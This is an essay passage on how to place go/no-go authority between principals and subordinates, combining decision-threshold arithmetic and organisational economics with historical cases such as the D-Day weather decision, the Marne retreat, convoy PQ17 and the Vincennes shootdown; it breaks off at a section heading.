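# Who should make the launch-or-abort decision: authority and the location of information in high-stakes operations

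## The launch-or-abort decision and who can make it

A go/no-go decision is a choice between starting or continuing an operation and holding or stopping it. A launch director makes one in the last minutes of a rocket countdown. A head of government makes one before sending a rescue force abroad, and a pilot makes one when deciding whether to attack a target with civilians nearby or turn away. The person with the right to decide often knows less than someone else involved, such as the engineer beside the rocket or the pilot over the target, so it is an open question who should decide.

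Organisational economics, which studies how firms and other bodies divide up decisions and information, treats this as a relation between a principal and a subordinate. The principal is the person or body that starts with the right to decide and can keep or delegate it. The subordinate is the person or machine that the principal can ask for advice or allow to decide. (Economists usually call the subordinate an "agent", but in computing that word now means software that takes a series of actions by itself.) Whether the principal should keep the decision depends on how serious mistakes would be, how much time there is, and who knows what.

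### Two errors and a threshold

A go/no-go decision can be wrong either as a false go, when an operation proceeds that somebody should have held or stopped, or as a false stop, when somebody holds or stops a sound operation. As long as the evidence is uncertain, a more cautious decider will make fewer false gos and more false stops, so the sensible amount of caution depends on how much harm each error does.

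Let p be the probability that the operation is sound, given everything the decider knows. A sound operation that goes ahead brings a gain G, a bad one that goes ahead brings a loss L, and holding brings nothing. On average, going is worth

pG − (1 − p)L

and it beats holding when that sum is above zero, which rearranges to

p > L / (L + G)

If G = 100 and L = 300, the values used in later sections, the threshold is 300/400, or 0.75. At p = 0.8, going has an expected value of 80 − 60 = 20. At p = 0.7, it has an expected value of 70 − 90 = −20, so the decider should hold even though the operation is more likely sound than not. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G, and would be one half if the two were equal.

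Pauker and Kassirer brought this rule into clinical practice in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, to settle when a doctor should treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their version, which starts from four outcomes: treated or untreated, with or without the disease. G is the difference that treatment makes to a sick patient, and L is the harm it does to a healthy one. Because both are measured against what would have happened without treatment, the rule works even when holding causes harm. The threshold varies widely with the stakes. Doctors may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, as *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out.

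### What waiting is worth

The threshold of L/(L + G) doesn't account for the option to wait, which is often available. A launch team can hold the countdown for another reading, and a commander can wait for one more report.

Waiting for a report is worthwhile only if the report could change the decision. Suppose p is 0.8, so going at once is worth 20. A report that is right 90 per cent of the time would raise p to about 0.97 with good news and lower it to about 0.31 with bad. The decider would go after good news and hold after bad, which would raise the average value of the operation from 20 to 66. A report that is right only 55 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because p would still be about 0.77 after bad news and the decider would go anyway.

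Against this stands the chance that the opportunity closes in the meantime. Call that chance c, and take the simplest case, in which the next report will settle the matter completely. Waiting is then worth (1 − c)pG: the decider collects the gain only if the operation is sound and the window is still open, and never suffers the loss. Going at once is better when

p > L / (L + cG)

With the same stakes and a one-in-ten chance of losing the opportunity, the decider should require a probability of about 0.97 before going now. The threshold falls to 0.86 if the chance of losing the opportunity is even, and returns to 0.75 if the loss is certain. The same evidence can therefore justify holding in the morning and going in the evening, even though the operation itself hasn't changed.

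Doctors follow a similar pattern when a test is available. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a lower threshold, below which the doctor neither tests nor treats, and an upper one, above which the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, it is best to test before deciding whether to treat.

### Three kinds of information

The formula also helps to sort out what a decider needs to know, because its terms often depend on knowledge that different people hold.

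People close to the operation usually know the scene and the equipment, such as the wind at the pad, the pressure in a tank or the guards at a gate, and this knowledge mostly determines p. People near the top tend to know what success would be worth and what failure would lead to elsewhere, which determines G and L and therefore the threshold. An engineer may be right that p is 0.8 and still give the wrong answer if the principal knows that L is 900 rather than 300, which raises the threshold to 0.9.

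The decision also depends on what other units are doing. A sound plan becomes a bad one if the supporting force is late, and no single unit can see all the others. Admiral Bertram Ramsay, who commanded the Allied naval forces in the Normandy landings of 1944, had to co-ordinate the movement and then the fire of thousands of ships, landing craft and aircraft. American naval commanders complained that his orders were too detailed. In his despatch, printed in The London Gazette (1947), Ramsay replied that he had heard no argument to change his view that the highest naval level had to do the co-ordinating in full. He was defending his own orders after an operation that had succeeded. But the American forces shared ports with the British around the Isle of Wight, and it is hard to see how either side could have timed its own sailings without a commander above them both.

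### The possible arrangements

A principal who faces a go/no-go decision can choose among five arrangements:

1. Decide alone, on what the principal already knows.
2. Take advice and then decide.
3. Delegate, which means giving the decision to a subordinate whom the principal will not overrule.
4. Delegate within limits, leaving the choice to the subordinate inside bounds that the principal fixes beforehand, such as a maximum wind speed.
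5. Require several consents, so that any one of the people asked can stop the operation.

Much of the difference between these arrangements comes from who knows what and whether everyone wants the same thing. But requiring several consents changes the errors even when people have the same information and the same aim. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985) gives the arithmetic. If two reviewers err independently and must both agree, the probability that they approve an operation is the square of the probability that one would. If each passes 90 per cent of sound operations and 20 per cent of bad ones, together they pass 81 per cent of sound operations and 4 per cent of bad ones. When half of all proposals are sound, requiring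 both approvals lowers the overall error rate from 15 to 11.5 per cent, although more sound operations are rejected.

| Who must approve | Sound operations approved | Bad operations approved | Average value, G = 100, L = 300 | Average value, G = 300, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 15 | 125 |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% | 34.5 | 119.5 |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% | −4.5 | 130.5 |

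Requiring both reviewers to consent is the best rule when a mistaken launch does more harm than a mistaken abort. When a mistaken abort does more harm, it is the worst rule, and letting either reviewer approve is the best. This result depends on the reviewers' independence, since two people reading the same faulty gauge are hardly better than one. Getting both to consent also takes time, which matters a good deal when the launch window is closing. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) lists delay in reaching agreement among the familiar drawbacks of committees.

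### Eisenhower and the weather, June 1944

The Allied invasion of German-occupied Normandy depended on one go/no-go decision, which General Dwight Eisenhower, the Supreme Commander, had to make from a country house near Portsmouth, on the English side of the Channel. Rives (2014) counts more than 150,000 men, nearly 12,000 aircraft and almost 7,000 vessels ready for his order in *OK, We'll Go*. Moon and tide suited the plan on 5, 6 and 7 June, and the next chance was 19 June. Planners had also asked for "quiet weather", which the National WWII Museum's *Pressure, The D-Day Weather Forecast Story* defines as wind of no more than 18 knots at sea and 10 on the coast, visibility above three miles, and cloud below 8,000 feet covering no more than three-tenths of the sky.

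Three forecasting centres worked on the forecast, and they disagreed. The American centre, codenamed Widewing, looked for past weather charts that resembled the present one and assumed that the weather would repeat itself. The British Meteorological Office at Dunstable also used readings from the upper air, and one of its leading forecasters thought anything beyond 48 hours was speculation. The Admiralty ran the third centre. Pfeffer writes that only two men briefed Eisenhower, Group Captain James Stagg of the Royal Air Force and his American deputy, Colonel Donald Yates. They combined the work of all three centres, so Eisenhower did not have to settle the disagreements himself. His staff had also tested the forecasters. Every Monday that spring, Stagg forecast the weather for an imaginary invasion on the Thursday, and the staff then compared the forecast with what happened. This gave Eisenhower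 some idea of how far to trust the advice before he needed it.

On the evening of 3 June, two of the three forecasting centres favoured a forecast that meant postponing the operation, according to *D-Day Analyses* (2014), a reconstruction by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Stagg told Eisenhower to expect complete cloud cover on 5 June, at times as low as 500 feet, with gusts of up to 39 miles an hour. Eisenhower provisionally postponed the operation, waited for one more report, and confirmed a 24-hour delay at about 4.15 a.m. on 4 June. The sky over Portsmouth was clear at the time. Some ships had already sailed and had to turn back.

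By that evening Stagg's forecast had improved to a fair interval on 6 June, with half the sky under cloud at 2,500 to 3,000 feet. This still fell short of what the planners had asked for, and the commanders were divided. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, the two senior airmen, Arthur Tedder and Trafford Leigh-Mallory, thought the forecast too marginal for air support. Eisenhower provisionally ordered the slower ships to sail, so that the operation could still go ahead and he could hear one more forecast before committing. Early on 5 June Stagg reported that the forecast held. Eisenhower asked Montgomery, Ramsay and Leigh-Mallory in turn, all three said go, and he gave the order. Witnesses later disagreed about his words, whether he sat or paced, and whether he took under a minute or a full five, so these details deserve little weight.

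On 5 June Eisenhower accepted a forecast that missed the official limits, and the formula for waiting shows why that was reasonable. On the morning of 4 June, a day's delay did little harm because 6 June was still available. A day later, waiting meant losing two weeks, because some ships would not have had the fuel for 7 June. In an account reprinted by The Saturday Evening Post (2010), Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, described what the men in the room had in mind. Thousands of briefed soldiers could not stay shut in their ships for a fortnight, and letting them out would almost certainly give the plan away. The silence of nearly a hundred war correspondents would arouse suspicion. The Soviet Union had also timed a great offensive in the east to match the landings.

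Both decisions proved right, the second with some luck. In a cable to Washington on 6 June, which DocsTeach reproduces, Eisenhower called the previous day's weather "impossible". The weather for the landings was poor but good enough. Stagg later reported that an invasion on the next suitable tides would have met the worst Channel weather for twenty years, and Eisenhower wrote back to "thank the Gods of war we went when we did", according to the Met Office's *A synoptic chart for 6 June 1944*. Nobody knew this on 5 June. On 17 June the same forecasting teams, reporting through the same channel, agreed that the weather ahead would be calm. They were badly wrong, and ECMWF thinks that an invasion relying on that forecast would probably have ended in calamity.

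ECMWF also ran a modern forecasting model on the surviving observations, and the results show how much waiting through the last two or three days improved the forecast. A run starting 84 hours before noon on 5 June predicted conditions in the Channel that were too mild, while runs starting 60 and 36 hours ahead predicted the storm. For 6 June, the earliest run would have cast doubt on the landing, but the later ones roughly matched the actual weather. These results somewhat overstate how well the model could have done in 1944, because each run used observations from several hours after its starting time.

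Eisenhower took advice and then decided himself, which suited the way information was spread among his forces. A captain off the French coast could see the waves around him but not the next day's weather, which was still over the Atlantic. Some 500 stations in the British Isles sent hourly reports to Dunstable, and one of them, a post office on the west coast of Ireland, gave early warning of the storm. Stagg knew the weather better than Eisenhower did, but he and Yates left the room before the commanders weighed it against fuel, secrecy and the Soviet offensive. If the rule had required every senior commander's consent on the evening of 4 June, the airmen's doubts might have held the fleet until the tides of 19 June. Eisenhower did not ask his own superiors either. He had telephone lines to London and Washington but used neither for advice, according to American Heritage's *Eisenhower's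 call to proceed with D-Day was anything but inevitable*. He already knew the stakes they could have told him about, and he lacked only the forecast. Information is seldom so easy to pass on, but Stagg could deliver the forecast in a few minutes, and it stayed useful for a day.

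## Moving the information or moving the authority

Much of what people close to an operation know is harder to convey than Stagg's weather forecast. A technician may hear that a pump sounds wrong without being able to say why, and what a pilot sees on a street can change before he finishes describing it. A principal who lacks such knowledge can either have someone report it or delegate the decision to someone who already has it.

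### Knowledge of time and place

The classic argument for sending decisions down comes from a dispute over whether a government could plan a whole economy. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that a committee of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he thought planners had overlooked "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail half empty, and a manager who knows of an idle machine. Hayek argued that almost everybody knows something of this sort that nobody else does, and that it is useful only if that person makes the decision or takes an active part in it.

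Such knowledge is also hard to summarize. Producing a statistic means lumping together things that differ in place or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. Knowing the total empty space on all the steamers at sea doesn't help a merchant who needs a ship in a particular port on Thursday. Hayek concluded that a central planner would have to leave decisions of this kind to the "man on the spot".

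People often quote that phrase without Hayek's next point, which is that the man on the spot cannot decide well using only the facts of his own surroundings, because he also has to fit his decision into what everyone else is doing. In a market, prices give him enough information to do this. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economise on it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it.

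A rocket launch or a rescue raid has no such price. The nearest equivalent is for the principal to state what success and failure would be worth, G and L in the earlier formula. A subordinate can then work out the threshold without knowing the diplomacy behind those values, but he still won't know whether the supporting force is on time.

### Two costs that pull in opposite directions

Hayek assumed that knowledge is scattered but hardly discussed the cost of transferring it. Jensen and Meckling (1992) centred their theory on that cost in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*. They call knowledge "specific" if it is costly to transfer and "general" if the cost is low, with every degree in between. They count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so sending a physics book does not transfer physics. Understanding takes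 time, and for some decisions the delay means losing the opportunity.

It is misleading to look back at a failure and find that one easily sent message would have prevented it, because somebody would have had to know beforehand that this fact, out of thousands, was going to matter. Without that knowledge, the only way to be sure of sending it is to send everything, and the recipient then has to read it all. The relevant effort is therefore that of sending and reading all the information.

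In a market, a person who knows better than the owner how to use something can buy it, so the right to decide moves to the person with the knowledge without anyone arranging it. Inside an organisation, a lieutenant can't buy his colonel's right to call off an attack. Somebody has to assign each decision, and then worry about whether the person who receives it will use it for the organisation's purposes or his own.

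Jensen and Meckling draw this as two curves. Let x be the number of levels between the top of the organisation and the person who decides. I(x) is the cost of poor information, which covers both the expense of gathering knowledge and the mistakes people make without it. A(x) is the cost of conflicting aims, which includes the expense of supervision and whatever harm supervision fails to prevent. As the decision moves down towards the people with the relevant knowledge, I falls. A starts at zero, because the chief executive has no conflict with himself, and rises faster and faster. The best level is the one at which

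I(x) + A(x)

is lowest. At that point one more step down would save exactly as much in information as it would add in conflict.

Even when authority sits at the best level, the organisation will make some mistakes from ignorance and others from self-interest, because eliminating either kind would cost more than it saved. The cost of poor information is lowest where the relevant specific knowledge is, which can be high in the hierarchy, so moving authority down does not always reduce it. A machine operator knows the quirks of one machine, but the finance director is more likely to know how much the firm should borrow.

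### A report that loses value as it travels

The example from the previous section can show what delay does to this balance. As before, the operation is sound with probability 0.8, a good outcome is worth 100 and a bad one costs 300. If the decider knew the truth, he would go only when the operation was sound, and the average value would be 80. If he relies instead on a report that is right with probability a, and goes only when it is favourable, the average value is

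80a − 60(1 − a) = 140a − 60

Suppose an observer at the scene is right 95 per cent of the time, and that his report loses five percentage points of accuracy for every hour it travels, because conditions change. Each hour then reduces the expected payoff of following the report by 7. Once accuracy falls below about 57 per cent, the decider does better to ignore the report and launch regardless, for an expected payoff of 20.

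Suppose any of three people could make the decision. Headquarters receives the report after four hours, an area commander after one, and the commander on the scene immediately. The loss from conflicting aims is zero at headquarters, 8 for the area commander and 20 for the commander on the scene, who may, for instance, be too keen to attack. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with others.

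| Who decides | Cost of poor information | Cost of conflicting aims | Total | Total if conditions change twice as fast | Total if a radio link brings reports to both higher levels in half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 35 | 0 | 35 | 60 | 10.5 |
| Area commander | 14 | 8 | 22 | 29 | 18.5 |
| Commander on the scene | 7 | 20 | 27 | 27 | 27 |

In the first case, the area commander should make the decision. If conditions change twice as fast, the report is worthless by the time it reaches headquarters, so the commander on the scene should decide despite his bias. With a good radio link, headquarters should keep the decision. The three cases differ only in the speed of events or messages, not in the people or their aims.

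The table leaves out the chance that the opportunity disappears while the report is on its way. If a quarter of opportunities disappear within four hours, the total cost of deciding at headquarters rises from 35 to about 46. The table also leaves out anything headquarters knows about the stakes that the commander on the scene does not. When headquarters has such knowledge, the commander's cost of poor information is higher than 7.

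### Decentralised firms in the Great Recession

If fast change favours local decisions, firms that had already given power to local managers should cope better when their markets become turbulent. They could also cope worse, since a crisis may call for closures and dismissals that local managers will resist. The directors of the American chemical company DuPont argued about this during the slump of 1920–21. One senior manager wanted to appoint a "dictator" with full authority to meet the crisis, while another wanted each product division to adapt to its own conditions. After months of debate and worsening losses, the company decentralised.

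Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, put the two views into one small model. A plant manager knows which course of action is best. With probability α the course he prefers is also the most profitable one, and otherwise his choice costs the firm k. Headquarters can watch the results at a cost C and overrule him if it sees that he has chosen badly, which it manages to detect with probability P. The gain from keeping control at headquarters is then

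P(1 − α)k − C

With α = 0.5, k = 40, P = 0.5 and C = 5, central control gains 5. A crisis that raises k to 60 increases the gain to 10, which is the argument for a dictator in a crisis. But headquarters also finds it harder to tell a bad choice from bad luck in turbulent times. If P falls to 0.1 as well, the gain becomes a loss of 2, and headquarters should let the manager decide. The theory therefore allows either answer, and only evidence can show which effect is larger.

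The economists had two sets of data. For the first, interviewers telephoned plant managers at manufacturing firms with 50 to 5,000 workers in ten wealthy countries, mostly in the summer of 2006, before the financial crisis. They asked how much a manager could invest without permission, and who really decided on new products, sales and marketing, and hiring. The managers did not know that anyone was scoring their answers, and the interviewers did not know how well the firms were doing. For 1,330 of the firms, the economists also had accounts from which to measure later sales growth. The second set came from a US Census Bureau survey of about 8,800 plants. Managers answering it in 2010 had to recall conditions in 2005, so their memories may have distorted the answers.

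Aghion and colleagues then divided industries according to whether their exports had fallen between 2006–07 and 2008–09. In industries where exports had fallen, sales at decentralised firms fell by 8.2 per cent a year, against 11.8 per cent at centralised ones. In the other industries there was practically no difference. The American plants showed nearly the same gap, 3.5 percentage points. There was no such gap before 2008, and it had closed about five years later, so it is hard to attribute to decentralised firms being better run.

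Turbulence seems to explain at least part of the result. The economists measured it by how many products plants in an industry added or dropped. Decentralised plants did better where this turnover had risen most. Once the calculation allowed for that, the link between decentralisation and the fall in exports shrank by a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. The study did not assign firms to be centralised or decentralised, so some unmeasured trait could have helped decentralised firms specifically in the hardest-hit industries. Comparing plants within the same company, which removes differences between companies, gave similar results.

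The study supports Hayek's argument about rapid change. But a plant manager choosing products makes many small decisions and can correct most of them, while a go/no-go decision may allow only one attempt. The economists themselves say decentralisation will be the wrong choice in many settings.

### Hentsch's drive to the Marne, September 1914

In early September 1914 the German armies that had marched through Belgium were close to Paris, and the French and British were counter-attacking along the River Marne. Helmuth von Moltke, Chief of the German General Staff, was directing the campaign from Luxembourg, more than 150 miles from his First Army on the far right of the line. Wireless messages took eight hours to get through, and sometimes twelve. The First Army, under Alexander von Kluck, and the Second, under Karl von Bülow, had drifted apart, leaving a thinly held gap of about thirty miles.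 By 8 September Moltke had no clear picture of the battle.

Moltke sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, an intelligence officer on his staff, to tour five armies by car, a round trip of about 400 miles. Before the war, Moltke had held that an officer from headquarters could tell commanders by word of mouth all they needed to know of his intentions, according to HistoryNet. Such officers could also give orders in the chief's name if necessary, a custom dating from the war of 1870.

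Moltke gave Hentsch his instructions orally, and two versions of them survive. *The Hentsch Inquiry* (Edmonds, 2024), which reprints a British brigadier's 1922 article, gives both. A German army inquiry in 1917 concluded that Hentsch was to report on the situation and could give binding orders only if the right wing had already begun to move back, in which case he was to direct the movement so as to close the gap. Hentsch, however, wrote that Moltke had charged him to order a general retreat "in case of necessity" and had given him full powers to do so. That would have let him judge the need for himself, without waiting for a retreat to begin.

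Hentsch spent the night of 8 September at Bülow's headquarters. Early the next morning Bülow decided to withdraw behind the Marne, and Hentsch agreed. Hentsch then drove to the First Army, discussed the situation with Kluck's chief of staff, and in the afternoon ordered the army to retreat in the name of the Supreme Command. The two withdrawals ended the German advance on Paris. Hentsch went on serving, despite a rumour in Germany that a court martial had shot him for giving the order. He asked for an inquiry, which cleared him on the ground that Bülow's withdrawal had met the condition in Hentsch's instructions. Von Kluck (1920), in *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914*, put the responsibility for his army's retreat on the Supreme Command. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik*, an essay on the German practice of setting subordinates an aim and leaving them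 the method, holds that it is still unclear whether Hentsch had the authority to order a retreat at all.

Sending Hentsch by car with the authority to decide was defensible. An officer at the front who asked Luxembourg for a decision by wireless would have waited between sixteen hours and a full day for the answer. Hentsch took about a day to reach the First Army and could decide as soon as he arrived. He had also just come from the Second Army, so he knew the situation on both sides of the gap, which neither army commander did.

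The trouble was that, under the inquiry's version of the terms, Bülow's decision about his own army gave Hentsch power over Kluck's, although Bülow could not see Kluck's front. Hentsch had also spent the night with Bülow, so it is hard to know how separate their decisions were. Nobody at the First Army could check what Moltke had authorised, because he had not written it down. Kluck's chief of staff later suggested that the three armies of the right wing should have had a single commander, or that the Supreme Command should have opened a forward headquarters. Either would have put the people with authority close enough to learn what was happening, and their authority would not have depended on one man's memory of a conversation.

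The inquiry left it to historians to judge whether the retreat was a mistake, and they have not settled the question. The German official history stated that Kluck would certainly have won if he had turned the French flank. After the war, Moltke's chief of operations doubted that even this would have decided the campaign.

### The order to scatter convoy PQ17, July 1942

The supreme commander knew too little during the Battle of the Marne. In July 1942 the British Admiralty in London knew much more than its officers at sea, but its order still led to disaster.

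Convoy PQ17 left Iceland for northern Russia at the end of June with 35 merchant ships, two of which soon turned back. Commander Jack Broome led its close escort, and Rear Admiral Louis Hamilton's cruisers covered it from a distance. The Admiralty feared the German battleship *Tirpitz*, which could have destroyed the escort and then the convoy. British codebreakers were reading German naval signals, so the Admiralty in London knew by 4 July that *Tirpitz* had moved to a fjord in the far north of Norway, within reach of the convoy's route. Hamilton received some of this intelligence, but Broome did not.

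Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the professional head of the Royal Navy, had to make the decision. That evening he asked Norman Denning, the intelligence officer who tracked the German heavy ships, whether he could be certain that *Tirpitz* was still at anchor. Denning could not be certain, but he believed it was, because none of the usual signs of a sailing had appeared. For instance, German submarines near the convoy had received no warning to look out for their own battleship. But deciphered messages reached London hours after the Germans had sent them, so the lack of a warning did not prove that the ship was still at anchor. This account rests largely on the later recollections of Denning and his colleagues.

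In three signals between 9.11 and 9.36 p.m., the Admiralty ordered the cruisers to withdraw westward at high speed, told the convoy to disperse because of the threat from surface ships, and then told it to scatter. The officers at sea took the haste to mean that *Tirpitz* was almost in sight. Broome took his six destroyers to join Hamilton for the battle he expected, so the merchant ships lost most of their protection as well as their formation.

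*Tirpitz* was still in the fjord. It sailed the next day, and the German command recalled it that evening because aircraft and submarines were already sinking the scattered ships. Twenty-two of the merchant ships sank and eleven reached Russia. Histories often give the losses as 24, which includes a fleet oiler and a rescue ship. Three of the 22 had been hit before the order to scatter, so the order did not cause every loss.

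It made sense for London to decide, because the intelligence was there and the escort could not know where *Tirpitz* was until it came over the horizon. The decision went wrong mainly through poor judgement. Pound asked whether he could rule out an attack, when he should have asked how likely one was and how the losses would compare. Scattering gave ships a better chance against a battleship but a worse one against aircraft and submarines, which were certainly present. It was also nearly impossible to undo, because ships spread over the Arctic under radio silence could not form up again. Waiting a few hours for better intelligence had risks too, but it would have kept both choices open.

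The Admiralty made matters worse by signalling the order without the uncertainty behind it. If Broome and Hamilton had known that London was only guessing, they might have kept the destroyers with the merchant ships. A short message would have been enough to tell them. This criticism depends little on hindsight, because the Admiralty already knew that its doubt about *Tirpitz* was the reason for the order. Keeping the codebreaking secret limited what it could tell Broome, but it could have been plainer with Hamilton.

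### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas. The flight was nearly half an hour late, and military and civil aircraft shared the airport. About seven minutes after takeoff, the ship's captain, Will Rogers, ordered his crew to fire two missiles at the plane. All 290 people on board died.

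Rogers was on the scene, and the rules of engagement allowed him to fire in self-defence. His ship also carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft. Yet his crew told him that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter and that it was descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's computer records that the aircraft had been climbing throughout and that its radio transponder was sending a civilian code. An operator had also reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

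The correct information was therefore a few metres from the man who needed it. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged him, but others kept reporting a descending fighter. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to interpret what they saw to fit what they already believed. The captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, but he did not press the point with Rogers in time.

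Rogers also told his superior in the Gulf that he meant to fire if the aircraft came closer. The superior agreed, provided Rogers warned it first. The superior's consent added little because he was relying on the same mistaken report. The ship broadcast warnings on emergency frequencies, but the airliner's crew did not reply, and they may not have realised the messages were for them.

Authority was reasonably placed in this case, but the information was wrong. No headquarters could have gathered and checked the evidence in seven minutes, and holding fire could also have been fatal. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 of its crew, after the ship failed to defend itself. It is harder to say how much poor judgement also contributed to the error. The investigation held that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he had been told, while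 critics argued that he had been too quick to seek a fight. The criticism is stronger for his earlier decision to chase the gunboats, which took the cruiser into Iranian waters. There had been more time to consult about that decision, and a distant commander could have weighed the risk without knowing any aircraft's altitude.

A commander on the scene gets some facts sooner, but he still depends on the people and instruments that report them. Jensen and Meckling's definition of transfer applies at any distance, even within one room.

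### The case for central control

None of these cases shows that decisions generally belong lower down. The French side of the Marne campaign is one of the best examples of what only a centre can do. In late August 1914 the French commander, Joseph Joffre, realised that the main German attack was coming through Belgium. Between 31 August and 2 September he moved troops from three of his armies by rail to the area around Paris, where he needed superior numbers. A general in Lorraine could have known everything about his own front and still been unable to judge whether his corps would do more good 200 miles away. Joffre also toured his armies by car and sent their commanders hundreds of personal messages and telephone calls. HistoryNet contrasts this with Moltke, who stayed in Luxembourg and left his generals wide freedom. Both men had the formal right to coordinate their armies, but Joffre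 did much more to find out what was happening.

Some information is also hard to send down the chain of command. Intelligence may depend on a secret source, and a government's view of a possible war may rest on months of talks. The people at the top then have the specific knowledge, so delegating the decision would increase the harm from poor information.

Political stakes also matter a great deal, because one officer's action can commit a whole country. Abel, a US Coast Guard officer, argued in 1990 that commanders in the field had lost too much of their independence. Even he would reserve a few decisions for the very top, including the use of weapons of mass destruction and the first use of force against anyone with whom the country is at peace. He wanted leaders to set an operation's goals and leave the methods to the officers carrying it out.

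He was complaining about the effect of satellites and modern radio. For most of history a commander could direct only those who could see or hear him, and distance kept everyone else independent. By the 1970s the White House could talk to a single ship or aircraft anywhere in the world, and presidents and defence secretaries did so. During the *Mayaguez* crisis of 1975, after Cambodian forces had seized an American merchant ship, President Gerald Ford personally directed warning shots by a circling aircraft. On another occasion Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was steering a navy boat around Beirut harbour from a microphone in the Pentagon. A junior officer who knew the harbour happened to be in the room, and he shouted that the course would take the boat into shallow water at low tide.

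A good link can also overload the person at the top. The British flagship in the Falklands war of 1982 handled about 800 printed messages a day, more than any head of government could have read and thought about. Vice Admiral Joseph Metcalf, who commanded the American invasion of Grenada the following year, flooded his superiors with situation reports so that they would spend their energy reading instead of giving him instructions. An enemy can also jam the link, and officers used to waiting for orders may then do nothing. Abel feared that they would never learn to decide if their superiors always decided for them.

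Abel was an advocate, and he chose examples that supported his case. He attributes the failure of one American bombing campaign in Vietnam to interference from Washington and the greater success of a later one to Washington's restraint, but the two campaigns also had different aims and came at different stages of the war. His argument is easiest to make in cases like the Beirut boat, where the distant official lacked a simple local fact and had no special knowledge to make up for it.

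Jensen and Meckling argue that whether better communications should centralize or decentralize decisions depends on which knowledge becomes easier to move. When computers let the headquarters of Mrs. Fields' Cookies follow each shop's business in detail, it began giving shops daily and even hourly instructions. J.C. Penney, a department store chain, decentralized after installing satellite television. Its buyers in New York could now show their goods to every store manager at once, and the managers, who knew local tastes, chose what to stock. A military satellite link can likewise carry a pilot's pictures up to a general or the general's intelligence down to the pilot, so building the link does not settle which of them should decide.

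## Advice, delegation and vetoes in a yes-or-no decision

A fast link can bring a report to headquarters, but the sender may favor one decision. A pilot who has spent months training for a raid would probably like it to go ahead, and a safety officer who expects the blame for any accident would rather hold. Economists call advice "cheap talk" if the adviser gives up nothing by offering it, nobody can check it and it binds nobody. They have worked out how much a principal can learn from such advice, and when she would do better to let the adviser decide.

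### Why a biased adviser is only partly believed

The standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), concerns choices of degree. Suppose a principal has 100 troops in reserve and must decide how many to send to a threatened position. The number needed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Her subordinate knows the number but always wants to send ten more. This gap between what he wants and what she would want with the same information is his bias.

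If a commander took every report at face value, a subordinate who needed 40 troops would say he needed 50. If she subtracted ten from each report, he would say 60. He would exaggerate more each time she corrected for it, so she can't rely on exact figures.

A vaguer report can still be honest. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the subordinate reports only which of several intervals the need falls in. Here there are two, "few" (below 30) and "many" (above 30), and the principal sends the midpoint of the one he reports, 15 troops or 65. When the need is exactly 30, the subordinate would like 40, and he is indifferent between 15 and 65 because each is 25 away. If the need is lower he prefers 15, and if it is higher he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie.

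*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) shows that in this case each interval must be wider than the one before by four times the bias. With a bias of five, three intervals fit, about 13, 33 and 53 troops wide. With a bias of 25 or more, not even two fit, and the principal learns nothing. The reports are least precise when the need is large, because the adviser would also like the principal to believe the need is large when it is small.

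The principal would learn more if the subordinate thought she might be gullible. In Ottaviani's example, an adviser thinks there is a one-half chance that his listener will follow his advice literally, so he can add twenty to every troop figure he reports. A shrewd principal subtracts twenty and learns the true figure, while a gullible one sends twenty troops too many.

### Delegation when the choice is one of degree

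The principal could also let the subordinate decide how many troops to send. He would use everything he knows, but he would always send ten too many. If she took his advice instead, her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would be about 17.6 troops. If she ignored him and sent 50, it would be about 28.9. Delegation is therefore the best of the three options.

In this example, delegation beats advice whenever the advice conveys any information. When the bias is between 25 and about 29, the principal can't rely on anything the subordinate says about the need, but she should still let him decide. Above about 29, she does better to send 50 without consulting him.

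Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that delegation beats advice as long as the subordinate's bias is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. If she already knew that the need lay between 40 and 60, sending 50 would miss by only about 5.8 troops on average, so delegating to a subordinate who overshoots by ten would be worse.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the subordinate's proposal usually makes the principal worse off, unless their aims conflict severely. A subordinate who fears a veto adjusts his proposal to what the principal will accept, so it no longer reflects only what he knows.

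These results assume that the subordinate already has his information and that his superior knows his bias. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the subordinate chooses what to find out. If he makes the decision, he learns what matters to him. If he can only advise, he knows that she will discount advice based on that information, so in some settings he gathers information that is equally useful to both of them, and advice then does better than delegation. Another of Ottaviani's results is that advice also does better when she is unsure of his bias.

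### Going or holding

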